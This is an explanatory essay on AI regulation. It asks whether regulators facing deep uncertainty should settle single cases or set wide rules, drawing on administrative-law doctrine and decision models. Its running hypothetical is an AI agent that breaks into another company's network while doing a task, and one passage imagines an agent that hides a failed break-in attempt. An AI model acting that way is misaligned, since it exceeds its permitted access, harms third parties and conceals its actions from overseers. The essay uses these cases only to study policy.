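# Deciding Narrowly Under Deep Uncertainty as a Strategy for Regulating Advanced AI

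## What it means for a regulator to decide narrowly

To decide narrowly is to settle the case at hand and leave the larger question open. For example, a judge decides narrowly by ruling one police search unlawful on its facts, and widely by using the same case to set rules for when police may use any new kind of sensor. Some judges and legal scholars recommend deciding narrowly whenever a question is new and hard to understand. Questions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are both, so the advice has evident appeal for AI regulators, the public bodies that oversee the firms building and selling such systems.

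The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Officials who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and officials who wait for conclusive data may leave the public open to serious harm. A narrow decision seems to offer a middle course, since the official deals with the case at hand without committing to a general answer. But firms keep building in the meantime, and they may settle the general question through their habits and voluntary standards before any official does.

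### Narrow and wide, shallow and deep

The vocabulary of narrow decisions comes largely from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *The Supreme Court 1995 Term Foreword*, Sunstein (1996) defended "decisional minimalism", the practice of giving the narrowest rationale that will support a result. He distinguished a decision's width from its depth. A narrow decision settles little beyond the case at hand, while a wide one also settles many future cases. A shallow decision rests on modest reasons that people of different views can accept, while a deep one rests on a general theory. Minimalists prefer decisions that are both narrow and shallow. In *Testing Minimalism*, Sunstein (2005) wrote that they would rather live with uncertainty than risk resolving a hard issue too soon.

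A decision's width and depth can vary independently. Suppose a firm runs an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and the agent breaks into another company's network while trying to finish a job. A decision that holds the firm at fault because its staff ignored repeated alerts would be narrow and shallow. The regulator might instead reach the same result on the theory that a developer is responsible for whatever its agent does, as an employer is for an employee. That decision would still be narrow, because the order names one firm, but it would be deep, because the theory will influence later cases whether or not the regulator wants it to. A requirement that every agent keep a log of its actions would be wide and shallow, since people who disagree about most of AI policy could still support it.

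Lawyers say that a question is squarely presented when a real dispute or event makes it necessary to answer. Two American doctrines keep judges from deciding more than that. Under ripeness, a court declines to rule on a dispute that has not yet matured. Under avoidance, a court that can resolve a case on a lesser ground, such as the wording of a statute, does not decide the constitutional question. The break-in squarely presents the question of whether this firm took enough care, but not how all firms should test their agents before release, although anyone who investigates the break-in will soon encounter that question too.

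### Risk and deep uncertainty

The advice to go slowly depends on how little officials know, and their ignorance can take different forms. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they cannot. A car insurer faces risk because it can estimate how many drivers will crash next year, even though it cannot predict which ones. Uncertainty is deep when experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also covers disagreement over how to value the outcomes.

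Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, place AI in this category. A model's average error in training falls along a fairly regular curve as developers add data and computing power, but nobody can tell from that curve which tasks the model will be able to do. They cite FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark whose problems the mathematician Terence Tao expected to resist AI for several years. OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25 percent of them, where earlier models had managed 2 percent. They worry that by the time officials understand what a system can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. An insurer asked to price break-ins by AI agents would similarly have to guess how often the next generation of agents will attempt them, and what the agents will be connected to when they do.

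RAND recommends responding to deep uncertainty with policies that work tolerably well across many possible futures and that officials can adjust as they learn, rather than policies based on a best guess about one future. This is sound advice, but it does not by itself favour narrow decisions, because a wide rule that lapses after a year is easy to adjust and even a narrow ruling can create expectations that are hard to change.

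### The regulator's tools

A regulator's powers come from a statute, an act of the legislature, which often leaves much of the detail open. Within it the regulator usually has some mix of three tools:

- Rulemaking is the making of general, binding rules for the future, usually after public comment.
- Adjudication is the deciding of a single dispute or enforcement case, which may also set policy for later cases.
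- Guidance consists of statements of what the agency expects, which do not bind in law.

As *Chenery II Revisited* (Deacon, 2024) explains, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in two ways. It can write regulations that specify which practices are unfair or deceptive, or it can condemn a practice in a proceeding against one company, which warns everyone else that it will probably treat similar conduct the same way. Some statutes remove this choice. *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"* (Lawson and Postell, 2023) points out that the Environmental Protection Agency can set pollution standards only by rule, and that the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission can impose sanctions only by orders in individual cases.

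In American law, whether an agency uses a rule or an adjudication does not determine how widely its decision applies. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 defines a rule as an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect", so a rule may concern a single firm. An adjudication may affect the whole economy. Deacon recounts a case about the Excelsior Underwear company in which the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections, announced that employers must supply a list of their workers' names and addresses, but declined to apply the new policy to Excelsior. In 1969 most Supreme Court Justices thought that the Board had in effect made a rule without following the required procedure, though a slightly different majority let it enforce the policy against a later employer.

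### Chenery II and policy made case by case

American agencies owe most of their freedom to choose between rulemaking and adjudication to a dispute about a utility company. The managers of the Federal Water Service Corporation bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise the company. One of those plans would have converted their shares into more than 10 percent of the new company's common stock. The managers had committed no fraud, and no rule forbade the purchases, but the SEC refused to let them convert the shares. The Supreme Court set that refusal aside in 1943 because the SEC had relied on older court decisions that did not support it. The SEC then reached the same result based on its own experience with reorganisations and its reading of the statute. The managers argued that the agency could outlaw such profits only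 through a general rule for the future.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1947, in Chenery II. The Court conceded that an agency, unlike a court, can make rules for the future, and should fill the gaps in a statute that way "as much as possible". But a rigid requirement to do so would leave agencies unable to deal with some problems. An agency may face a problem it could not reasonably have foreseen, it may have too little experience to turn a tentative judgement into a hard rule, or the problem may vary too much for any general rule to capture. The Court therefore left the choice of method mainly to the agency's "informed discretion". An AI agent's break-in fits all three descriptions fairly well, so Chenery II is about the nearest thing in American law to a licence for regulators to decide narrowly.

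When an agency sets a new standard by deciding a case, the first firm is judged by that standard for conduct that is already over. The Court accepted this on condition that the harm of applying the standard retroactively is smaller than the harm of a result that defeats the statute. Justice Robert Jackson, in dissent, called the outcome "administrative authoritarianism".

Gary Lawson, a law professor, and Joseph Postell, a political scientist, want courts to read the decision much more narrowly. They note that only four Justices signed the opinion; one more agreed with the result alone, two dissented and two took no part. Their main objection is that the Constitution gives Congress no power to take a person's property by making new law while judging that person's case, so Congress cannot give an agency that power. Lawson and Postell limit the claim to cases that deprive someone of life, liberty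 or property, and admit that it rests on the Constitution's original meaning, from which current doctrine has moved far away. They ask for a presumption against lawmaking by adjudication. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Why the Court Should Reexamine Administrative Law’s Chenery II Doctrine*, a policy version of the argument, identifies the labour board, the FTC and the Drug Enforcement Administration as the agencies that would change most.

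Deacon answers that policymaking by adjudication is unavoidable. The SEC had a legal duty to decide whether the reorganisation was "fair and equitable". Administrative law also required it to give reasons, and to treat like cases alike or explain why it did not. Together, these duties turn any decision into a policy. He adds that such a policy is weaker than a regulation, because an agency may depart from its own precedent in the next case if it explains why, but it cannot use an individual case to depart from a regulation. He thinks it quite plausible that rulemaking is often the better way to make policy.

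Deacon's argument is strongest where someone has applied for approval and the agency must reply. It is weaker for enforcement, where the agency decides whom to pursue, and he concedes that a string of enforcement cases is more likely to reflect a decision to avoid rulemaking. The AI break-in is an enforcement case, so a regulator that pursued only the one firm could not claim that it had no alternative.

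### Scope, timing, stringency and binding force

People who argue over whether a regulator should "go slow" are often arguing about different things. A decision has a scope (how much it settles beyond the case at hand), a timing (how soon it comes after the problem appears), a stringency (how much it demands or how severely it punishes) and a binding force (whether the law compels anyone to obey). Narrowness concerns only scope. Here are four responses to the break-in.

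| Response | Scope | Timing | Stringency | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise the one firm | One firm, though the reasons may reach further | After the harm, once an investigation ends | From a token fine to a ruinous one | Binds that firm once final; a precedent for others |
| Issue guidance | All developers of agents | Can come quickly | Can ask for little or a great deal | None in law |
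| Set an interim rule | All such agents, until the rule lapses | Can come before the next incident | From a duty to keep logs to a ban on internet access | Full, for a limited time |
| Write a general code | Advanced AI as a whole, including problems nobody has yet met | Usually slow to prepare | Can be strict or lenient | Full |

The stringency column is the least informative, because the regulator can be harsh or mild with any of these tools. A regulator could bankrupt a firm with a narrow decision or require almost nothing of firms in a general code.

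The other dimensions also vary more freely than the table suggests. In 2018 news reports revealed abuses of location data that American mobile carriers had sold. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated, and in 2024 it ordered four carriers, including AT&T, to pay a total of nearly $200 million, ranging from about $12 million for Sprint to about $80 million for T-Mobile. The orders were narrow and heavy, and they came about six years after the news reports. They also turned out not to be binding. The Supreme Court had held in SEC v. Jarkesy (2024) that the SEC may not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings, because the accused has a right to a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the FCC's orders survived a similar challenge in June 2026 because no carrier had to pay until the Justice Department had won a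 fresh jury trial. An American regulator that wants to penalise one AI firm may therefore also have to go to court, depending on its statute.

Whether a rule is binding is also separate from how permanent it is. Kolt and colleagues compare several AI frameworks on this point. China's 2023 measures on generative AI bind service providers but have "interim" in their title, and Kolt and colleagues expected a later AI law to replace them. The American executive order of October 2023 imposed binding reporting requirements and lasted until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework is voluntary and open to regular revision. The European Union's AI Act is binding and hard to amend as a whole, but includes procedures for changing some of its key provisions.

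These distinctions matter when interpreting past cases. Suppose a regulator sends an industry a mild, unenforceable letter ten years after a problem appears, and the industry carries on as before. The letter may have failed because it was late, lenient or informal, so its failure is very weak evidence about narrow decisions. Similarly, if an early interim rule works well, it may have succeeded because it came early, regardless of its scope.

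### Why a regulator is not a court

Deciding narrowly may suit regulators less well than it suits judges. A court has to wait for a case. Even the U.S. Supreme Court, which chooses most of its cases, chooses among disputes that other people have brought, and if the parties settle, the question goes unanswered. Judges also learn mainly what the parties present. Courts have reason to decide no more than necessary partly because they can find out so little.

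A regulator can seek out the questions it decides. Where its statute allows, it can open an investigation because of a newspaper story, as the FCC did, and demand records from firms that nobody has accused of anything. It can choose to bring first a case whose facts raise the question it wants to answer. After the break-in, it could require every developer of agents to report similar incidents, and so learn how common they are before setting a general standard. It can also make a rule without a case. So a question may be "squarely presented" to a regulator partly because the regulator looked for it, and waiting for the right case is a choice the regulator makes.

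Courts and regulators also differ in who can settle the questions a narrow decision leaves open. A legislature or an agency can still take up what a court leaves undecided. If an agency leaves questions undecided, they may fall to the industry, or to a legislature that created the agency because it did not want to deal with such details itself.

### A question that evidence can answer

Sunstein (2006), in *Problems with Minimalism*, concluded that neither a rule nor a presumption can settle the choice between narrow and wide rulings, so the choice for AI must depend on the circumstances of AI. Suppose two regulators meet the same new problem at the same time, under deep uncertainty, and are equally willing to be strict and equally able to make binding decisions. One decides only the case at hand, and the other sets a wide rule. After some years, which of them has produced the lower total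 of decision costs and error costs? Decision costs are the time, money and effort spent on reaching decisions, including those passed on to later decision-makers. Error costs are the harm done by wrong decisions, which depends on both their number and their severity.

No two historical cases are matched so neatly, but defenders and critics of narrow decisions expect different outcomes in the cases that exist. If narrow decisions work as their defenders hope, regulators who began with one case should return to the question they left open with a better answer than they could have given at the start, and should still be able to impose it. If the critics are right, those regulators will return too late or not at all, or will write into law whatever the industry was already doing.

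## The legal case for narrow rulings and its limits

Sunstein made the best-known case for narrow rulings in his 1996 foreword, and later made much of the case against them. *Beyond Judicial Minimalism* (2008) restates his defence with many more doubts. He argued that narrow and shallow decisions are easier to reach and do less damage when they are wrong. They also leave room for democratic debate, treat the losing side with respect, and let judges agree on a result when they cannot agree on a theory. He was writing about judges, and regulators differ from judges in ways that affect nearly every step of the argument.

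### Cheaper decisions and smaller mistakes

*Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein, 2023) gives the claimed right to physician-assisted suicide as an issue on which a court may struggle to agree. Nine judges who look for a rule to cover every patient may argue for months and still split. They have less to find out and fewer points to disagree on if they decide only whether one state may stop one doctor from helping one dying patient.

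A regulator saves less than a court does by deciding narrowly. Many agencies answer to a single head or a handful of commissioners and employ specialists to prepare general rules, so they can write such rules more easily than a court can. When a court leaves a question open, the next litigants pay to gather the evidence and make the arguments. A regulator has to find, investigate and argue the next case itself. If AI agents break into ten more companies, it has to pay for ten more investigations, so deciding narrowly becomes expensive even if the first decision was cheap.

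The argument about the harm from mistakes carries over to AI regulation much better. A mistaken narrow ruling harms the parties and perhaps a few others in the same position, while a mistaken wide one harms everyone it governs until somebody changes it. In the 2023 chapter, Sunstein recommends small, reversible steps, such as living together before deciding whether to marry, for anyone who lacks reliable information and has reason to fear bad surprises. Regulators of advanced AI are in roughly that position. A regulator that barely understands why an agent broke into a network should hesitate before barring every agent from the internet.

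But officials also make mistakes by failing to act. If every agent on the market has the fault that caused the break-in, an order against one firm leaves most of the danger in place. A regulator can address that danger where a judge mostly can't. It can also limit the damage from a mistaken broad rule by giving the rule an expiry date, which courts can rarely do. The risk of error therefore gives a regulator good reason to be careful, but less reason to keep its rules narrow.

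### Room for debate and respect for losers

When the U.S. Supreme Court holds that the Constitution forbids a policy, Congress cannot restore the policy with an ordinary law. Narrow constitutional rulings therefore leave more for voters and legislators to decide. Sunstein wrote in 2006 that narrow rulings are sometimes preferable in large part because they give flexibility to politically accountable officials. An AI regulator is usually one of those officials or answers to one, so it is among those who gain that flexibility.

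Congress can overturn an agency's rule by statute, too. An agency that makes a rule after public comment also hears from people who would have no part in an enforcement case against a single firm. On this point, the argument for narrow rulings by judges comes close to being an argument for broad rules by regulators. The remaining reason for narrowness is that legislatures are slow to overrule agencies, so an official's decision on a question that bitterly divides the public may stand for years.

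The argument from respect is that a court that rules narrowly can avoid dismissing the losing side's deepest beliefs. The philosopher Tara Smith, a critic of minimalism, describes a typical case in *Reckless Caution* (2010). In Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's last majority opinion, the Supreme Court considered a law that restricted teenagers' access to abortion. The Court insisted on an exception for medical emergencies and avoided the larger dispute, so it did not tell either side that its deepest beliefs counted for nothing.

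Few people hold convictions of that kind about server logs, though people may hold them about chatbots that act as a child's friend. Even there, a regulator shows respect by giving modest reasons, which can support a wide rule as well as a narrow one. This is therefore an argument for shallow decisions, and it is little help in deciding how far a decision should reach.

### Agreement without a theory

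Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on what to do but not on why. For example, people can vote for the same law to protect an endangered species even if some care about nature for its own sake and others hope for new medicines.

In 2021 two AI policy researchers, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, applied the idea to their own field in *Bridging the gap*. Their colleagues seemed split between those worried about near-term harms, such as biased software, and those worried about long-term ones, such as losing control of very capable systems. Stix and Maas proposed that the two camps work together on selected policies both had reason to want, while keeping their separate views about what mattered most. A duty to report serious AI incidents would be a natural candidate, since either camp could use the reports.

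Such a duty would cover a whole industry, so in AI policy the idea supports wide decisions at least as readily as narrow ones, provided the reasons are shallow. But an agreement without a theory gives people little help with a case they did not foresee. The two camps might agree that firms must report break-ins, then disagree about whether a firm must report an agent that tried to break in, failed and hid the attempt.

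Smith sees a deeper problem in minimalists' appeal to stability, humility, neutrality, flexibility and democracy all at once. She argues that these aims give judges conflicting instructions, so minimalism is a collection of aims rather than a method. For instance, a regulator seeking stability would promise firms to treat the next break-in like the last one, while a regulator seeking flexibility would promise nothing. She is right that the aims conflict, but her objection is more damaging to a judge who adopts minimalism as a creed than to an official who asks only how many future cases an order should settle.

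### The costs of leaving things open

A narrow ruling leaves other people to work out what the law requires. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that a West Virginia judge should have recused himself from a coal company's case after the company's side had spent $3 million supporting his election. Smith recounts that the Court gave no clear guidelines and concluded only that this amount was too much. Elected judges whose supporters had spent less were left to guess whether they should recuse themselves too.

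Sunstein's main example in 2006 was affirmative action, where O'Connor preferred decisions fitted closely to the facts. In 2003 she voted to uphold the admissions system of the University of Michigan's law school, which weighed each applicant individually, and to strike down the undergraduate system, which gave minority applicants a fixed number of points. Her preference thus became a constitutional requirement that admissions offices make thousands of individual judgements in place of one calculation. Sunstein found this requirement hard to defend in principle. He warned that delegating decisions in this way may well lead to more errors in total, because the people who then make them are fallible too.

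His example of a worthwhile wide ruling is Miranda v. Arizona. For about thirty years before that decision, the Court had judged confessions one at a time, asking whether each suspect had confessed voluntarily given all the circumstances. Officers could not know in advance how long they might question a tired or frightened suspect, and lower courts had to weigh the facts afresh in each case. In 1966 the Court required officers to give suspects in custody a fixed set of warnings about their rights, including the right to stay silent and the right to a lawyer. The Court supplied virtually the exact words, as Schauer (2006) notes in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* Judges could then start from a much simpler question.

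Miranda is also evidence for starting narrowly, because the Court learned from those earlier cases what a rule had to deal with. Defenders of narrow decisions hope that courts will return to open questions better informed in this way, but here it took three decades, during which the law was confused. If an AI regulator took thirty years to settle on a rule for break-ins by agents, the products it was written for would probably no longer be on sale.

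Sunstein rejects any general presumption for narrow rulings, but the 2023 chapter describes when each approach tends to work. Firm rules suit officials who face many similar decisions and a public that needs to plan. Delegation suits those who can hand the question to someone with more time and expertise. A regulator has good reason to take a small step after a first break-in, when it has seen only one odd event. Once there have been fifty, the problem is recurring, and a company deciding whether to connect its agent to customers' computers needs to know the rules beforehand. Unpredictability is therefore a more serious fault in a regulator than in a court, since much of a regulator's job is to tell an industry in advance what it may do.

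### One case as a sample

Defenders of case-by-case law usually say that a real dispute shows a judge how a rule will work in practice. Schauer, a legal scholar, argued that the dispute may mislead the judge instead. A rule governs a large class of future events, and the case in court is a single example that nobody chose for being typical. Psychologists have found that people overestimate the likelihood of whatever comes easily to mind. Someone who buys insurance a week after a hurricane, for example, will overestimate the chance of another. First impressions also anchor later estimates, even when people know about the effect. Because a judge has to decide the case as well as observe it, its peculiarities are even harder to ignore.

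Schauer illustrates this with Supreme Court rulings. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), a powerful Alabama official was using a libel suit against a newspaper during the civil rights struggle. The Court had almost no experience of libel law, and it adopted a rule so protective of the press that forty years later no other country had endorsed it. In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), a tyre worn bald had failed, and an expert witness blamed a manufacturing defect. The Court responded with a test aimed at bogus experts, although it had no serious data on how many experts are bogus.

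Courts also cannot be relied on to correct such mistakes quickly. A clear rule, even a bad one, discourages lawsuits from people who expect to lose under it, so the cases that would expose its faults seldom reach an appeal court. When one arrives, it is again a single case, which may also be unrepresentative. Schauer admits that his own examples may be unrepresentative, and he leaves it to others to test whether real cases distort judgement more than imagined ones do.

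Although Schauer attacks case-by-case lawmaking, his argument partly supports narrow decisions. If the first case is unrepresentative, a judge should decide it on narrow grounds, or even without giving reasons, and wait for more cases before making a rule. His criticism applies most strongly to drawing a broad rule from a single case, as an agency does when it uses one enforcement action to announce a policy for a whole industry.

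Legislatures and agencies make the same mistake. Megan's Law, the American statute on notifying communities about sex offenders, followed the murder of one seven-year-old girl, and Schauer observes that a single event often prompts an agency to make a rule. But a regulator that can demand incident reports from every developer can check whether the first incident was typical, which would answer much of Schauer's objection. Waiting for the next scandal would not answer it, and he warns that even a patient official may interpret every later case in light of the first.

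Rachlinski (2006), in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, accepts much of this criticism but argues that neither courts nor legislatures are generally better at making law. Courts make law from the bottom up, one dispute at a time, and may focus on the parties and miss the wider system. Legislatures work from the top down and may miss how a rule will affect particular people. Congress wrote the RICO statute to fight the mafia, for example, but prosecutors and private parties went on to use it in many ways Congress had not foreseen. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, also finds Schauer's warnings persuasive but thinks his verdict on judge-made law is perhaps too severe.

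Concrete detail sometimes helps people reason. Rachlinski describes a puzzle in which four cards show E, F, 3 and 8, and people must say which two to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an odd number on its back. Fewer than a quarter correctly choose E and 8. When the same puzzle is about whom to check for under-age drinking in a bar, about three quarters get it right. A regulator may likewise reason better about an AI agent's access to other computers when considering an actual break-in. Rachlinski notes that agencies can make law either by deciding cases or by writing general rules. They can therefore learn from a case without having to make the rule while deciding it.

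### Old law for new machines

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues that legislatures rarely need to pass new statutes for new technology, because courts can apply general law, such as negligence, fraud and contract. Courts would then make narrow decisions within very broad rules. For example, the duty to take reasonable care covers both haystacks and self-driving cars, and judges work out what it requires case by case.

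Old doctrines can cover many new situations. When a chatbot falsely accuses a real person of a crime, a court can ask whether the company was at fault in designing the system or in leaving the falsehood up, without deciding whether a machine can commit libel. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case in which a phone book printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". The court could apply libel law even though nobody had meant to write the offending words.

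The fit is worse where nobody can trace an accident to a human mistake, as when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that is not there. Dickinson suggests that courts could leave the loss with the victim, hold the maker liable without fault, presume carelessness until the maker disproves it, or compare the system's record with the average harm that humans and other AI systems cause. He does not choose among these options. Yet the choice determines who pays for such accidents, and a court that makes it will be making a wide decision based on one crash, which Schauer warned against.

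Dickinson's first reason for distrusting AI statutes comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. To regulate self-driving cars well, lawmakers would need to know what the sensors can do, how much risk people in each town will accept, and what the local roads are like. Much of this knowledge is scattered among individuals, and some of it does not exist until they are forced to choose. Dickinson points out that nobody is sure whether moderate drinking is harmful, even after at least a century of interest in the question, and he asks what hope there is of writing wise laws about generative AI.

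The drinking example also weakens Hayek's argument. Governments set blood alcohol limits for drivers without knowing whether a daily glass of wine is good for the heart. How much officials need to know depends on what a rule demands. Hayek's argument is strong against a detailed code for chatbot design but fairly weak against a duty to report security breaches, which would give regulators some of the knowledge they lack. A few developers also hold many of the most important facts about advanced AI, and a regulator with the right powers can demand them. Courts face a knowledge problem too, because a jury deciding whether a safer design was available needs much the same engineering knowledge as a regulator and has to learn it during a trial.

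His second reason is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the officials who oversee it. Large firms have a lot at stake in a rule, while each voter has little, and the firms employ the experts that lawmakers lack. Dickinson's example is California's privacy act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative with strong protections, and legislators hurried the act through to head it off. Lobbyists and industry insiders helped draft the act and softened its requirements. Large platforms could absorb the costs of compliance more easily than small competitors. Similarly, the small social network Bluesky stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required platforms to verify users' ages.

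These cases show that lobbyists can weaken a statute and that its costs can favour big firms, but not that Californians would have had more privacy without one. Firms can influence courts too, because a firm that expects to lose can pay to settle before the case sets a precedent. And when legislators hold back, somebody else may write the rules. In Dickinson's own account of the 1950s panic over comic books, publishers adopted a strict code to avoid government regulation, and it changed American comics for decades.

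His history of elevators raises a similar doubt. He presents it as a success for general principles, which legislatures then spoiled with fussy statutes. Some were silly, such as a Minnesota law that required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people, but others required safety clutches and automatic doors. In 1895 a Wisconsin court dismissed a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it. New York's highest court abandoned that requirement in 1916, in a case about a car. The general law did adapt, but too late to help people injured in the meantime.

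Dickinson's advice to regulators is mixed. He praises general laws like the one that gives the FTC power over unfair or deceptive practices, and he thinks that power already covers "dark patterns", screen designs that pressure or trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. An agency with such a statute could pursue AI firms case by case without waiting for a new one. But he fears that designers will abandon useful experiments because they cannot tell what an aggressive agency will call a dark pattern. A general ban on deception can deter designers in the same way, and an agency that enforces it through narrow rulings will reassure them only slowly.

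## Models of when to wait and when to act

Economists have tried to work out when a general rule becomes worth its cost. The simplest answer depends on the number of cases.

### How many cases justify a rule

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules, whose content officials settle before people act, with standards, whose content they settle afterwards, when judging someone's conduct. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to use because each driver has to guess what "carefully" means and each judge has to work it out again. A general rule is therefore worth writing when the number of cases multiplied by the saving per case exceeds the cost of writing it. For example, if a rule on how developers must confine their agents cost $2 million to research and write, and saved $40,000 in legal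 and investigative work each time the question came up, it would recover its cost after 50 cases.

Most of those cases will never reach a court. A firm deciding whether its agent may log in to a customer's network has to find out what the law requires even if nothing later goes wrong. In a market with hundreds of developers, the question could come up 50 times before a regulator finishes investigating its first break-in. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply how it applies to their plans, so a rule may prevent some harm as well as save legal fees.

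The test is less helpful when rules go out of date. If the question comes up 20 times a year and the rule is obsolete after two years, the rule saves only $1.6 million and is not worth writing. The test also leaves out error costs. It assumes that officials would answer the question about as well today as later, which people doubt under deep uncertainty.

### What waiting is worth

Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more information arrives. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Leaving the land alone has option value because a society can still build there later but cannot get the wilderness back once it has built. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied similar reasoning to companies. A firm that can put off building a factory until it knows its product's price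 should build now only if it expects more than a small profit.

A simple example shows how this applies to a regulator. There are two periods. At the start, the regulator does not know whether AI agents are dangerous enough to need a wide rule. It can impose one now, or it can decide only the break-in in front of it. At the end of the first period everyone learns the truth, and the regulator tries to correct any mistake. The result depends on four quantities:

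- C is the cost per period of a wide rule that turns out to be unneeded.
- H is the net harm per period of lacking a needed rule. It is the harm the rule would have prevented, beyond what the narrow decision prevents, minus the cost of the rule.
- r is the chance that officials cannot repeal an unneeded rule.
- q is the chance that the industry blocks a needed rule later.

Call the probability of danger p. If the regulator imposes the wide rule and there was no danger, it wastes C in the first period and, with chance r, another C in the second. The expected loss is (1 − p) × C(1 + r). If it decides narrowly and the danger was real, the public suffers H in the first period and, with chance q, H again in the second, for an expected loss of p × H(1 + q). The wide rule is better when

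p > C(1 + r) / [C(1 + r) + H(1 + q)]

| Situation | C | H | r | q | Wide rule is better if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator can correct either mistake | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| The industry is sure to block a later rule | 10 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 14% |
| Officials can never repeal an unneeded rule | 10 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Both of these obstacles are certain | 10 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
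| The danger is catastrophic | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | About 1% |

Waiting has the most option value in the third row. Suppose the chance of danger is 30 percent. A regulator that thinks it must either impose a permanent rule or never impose one will impose it, because the expected loss is 14 with the rule and 18 without it. But if the regulator can wait one period and then act, the expected loss from waiting falls from 18 to 9, and waiting becomes the better choice. The chance to act later is therefore worth 9, or nothing if the industry is sure to block the later rule.

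People who favour waiting therefore tend to stress r, while those who favour acting tend to stress q. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) argues that an industry which grows in the market also grows as an interest group, which is one reason q may be high. A later rule can also fail without any lobbying. Kolt and colleagues compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders does the most good before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. In the formula, a rule that comes too late to work counts the same as one the industry blocks.

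The example makes strong assumptions: the two periods count equally, reaching the narrow decision adds no losses, and the regulator knows C and H and cares only about average losses. The most important assumption is that everyone learns the truth after one period, whatever the regulator does.

Suppose instead that the regulator bans agents from the internet, so nobody finds out whether they were dangerous. The regulator never gets a reason to lift the ban, so an unneeded ban lasts for both periods. This sets r to 1 and raises the threshold to 40 percent. Or suppose that the regulator learns nothing from the narrow decision because firms keep their other incidents secret. A regulator that waited once will then wait again and never adopt a needed rule. This sets q to 1 and lowers the threshold to 14 percent. A duty to report incidents largely avoids both problems. Finding out whether regulators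 learn much by waiting in practice requires evidence rather than a model.

### When nobody trusts the probability

The formula also needs a value for p, and experts disagree widely about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews predictions of when AI will do most economically valuable work as well as people can. Prediction markets pointed to the 2030s. A large survey of experts gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and some leaders of AI laboratories expected such systems within four years. People in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often disagreed. Forecasts of harm vary even more. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a study of extreme risks from AI in which the 25th and 75th percentile forecasts differed by a factor of about 100.

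A regulator can sometimes decide despite this much disagreement, because it only has to know whether p is above or below the threshold. If one forecaster estimates p at 0.1 percent and another at 10 percent, both should oppose the wide rule when the threshold is 25 percent. When the threshold is 1 percent, the choice depends on which forecaster the regulator believes.

Minimax regret lets the regulator choose without assigning probabilities. An option's regret is how much worse off the regulator ends up than if it had known the truth from the start, and the regulator picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. With C at 10, H at 30 and both r and q at 0, the maximum regret is 10 for the wide rule and 30 for waiting, so the regulator should choose the wide rule.

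That answer is less cautious than it looks. In this example, minimax regret always gives the same result as assuming a 50 percent chance of danger, so a regulator using it would impose the rule even with good evidence that the true chance was 5 percent. The result also depends on which outcomes the regulator lists. If the list includes the possibility that the rule could delay medical research, a loss of 50, the largest regret from the rule exceeds that from waiting, and the recommendation changes to waiting.

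People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe usually argue that an unneeded rule wastes some money and delays some products, while the lack of a needed rule could lead to a great many deaths. If the harm from a missing rule (H) is 1,000 and the harm from an unneeded one (C) is 10, the regulator should act when the chance of danger is about 1 percent. The argument is strongest when the catastrophe is permanent, because a country can usually catch up after five years of too much regulation but may never recover from losing control of its AI systems.

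But H includes only the harm that the rule would actually prevent. Suppose the catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and a duty to keep logs would prevent 2 percent of it, or 20. Subtract the rule's own cost of 10 and H is only 10, so the threshold is 50 percent. C can also be very large. If advanced AI would soon have cured a common cancer, a rule that needlessly delayed it would cause deaths too. Asymmetric costs therefore support cheap rules that work much more strongly than an expensive rule whose main merit is that it addresses something terrible.

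### Models of how fast AI should spread

Lawyers who recommend waiting want officials to delay a rule. Economists who study AI often use the word differently and may want society to delay the technology, which usually requires a rule. Both groups can appeal to option value and reach opposite conclusions about whether to regulate now.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes a planner a little more confident that none is coming. The planner should therefore introduce the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would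 do the least harm, and extend it to the others as confidence grows.

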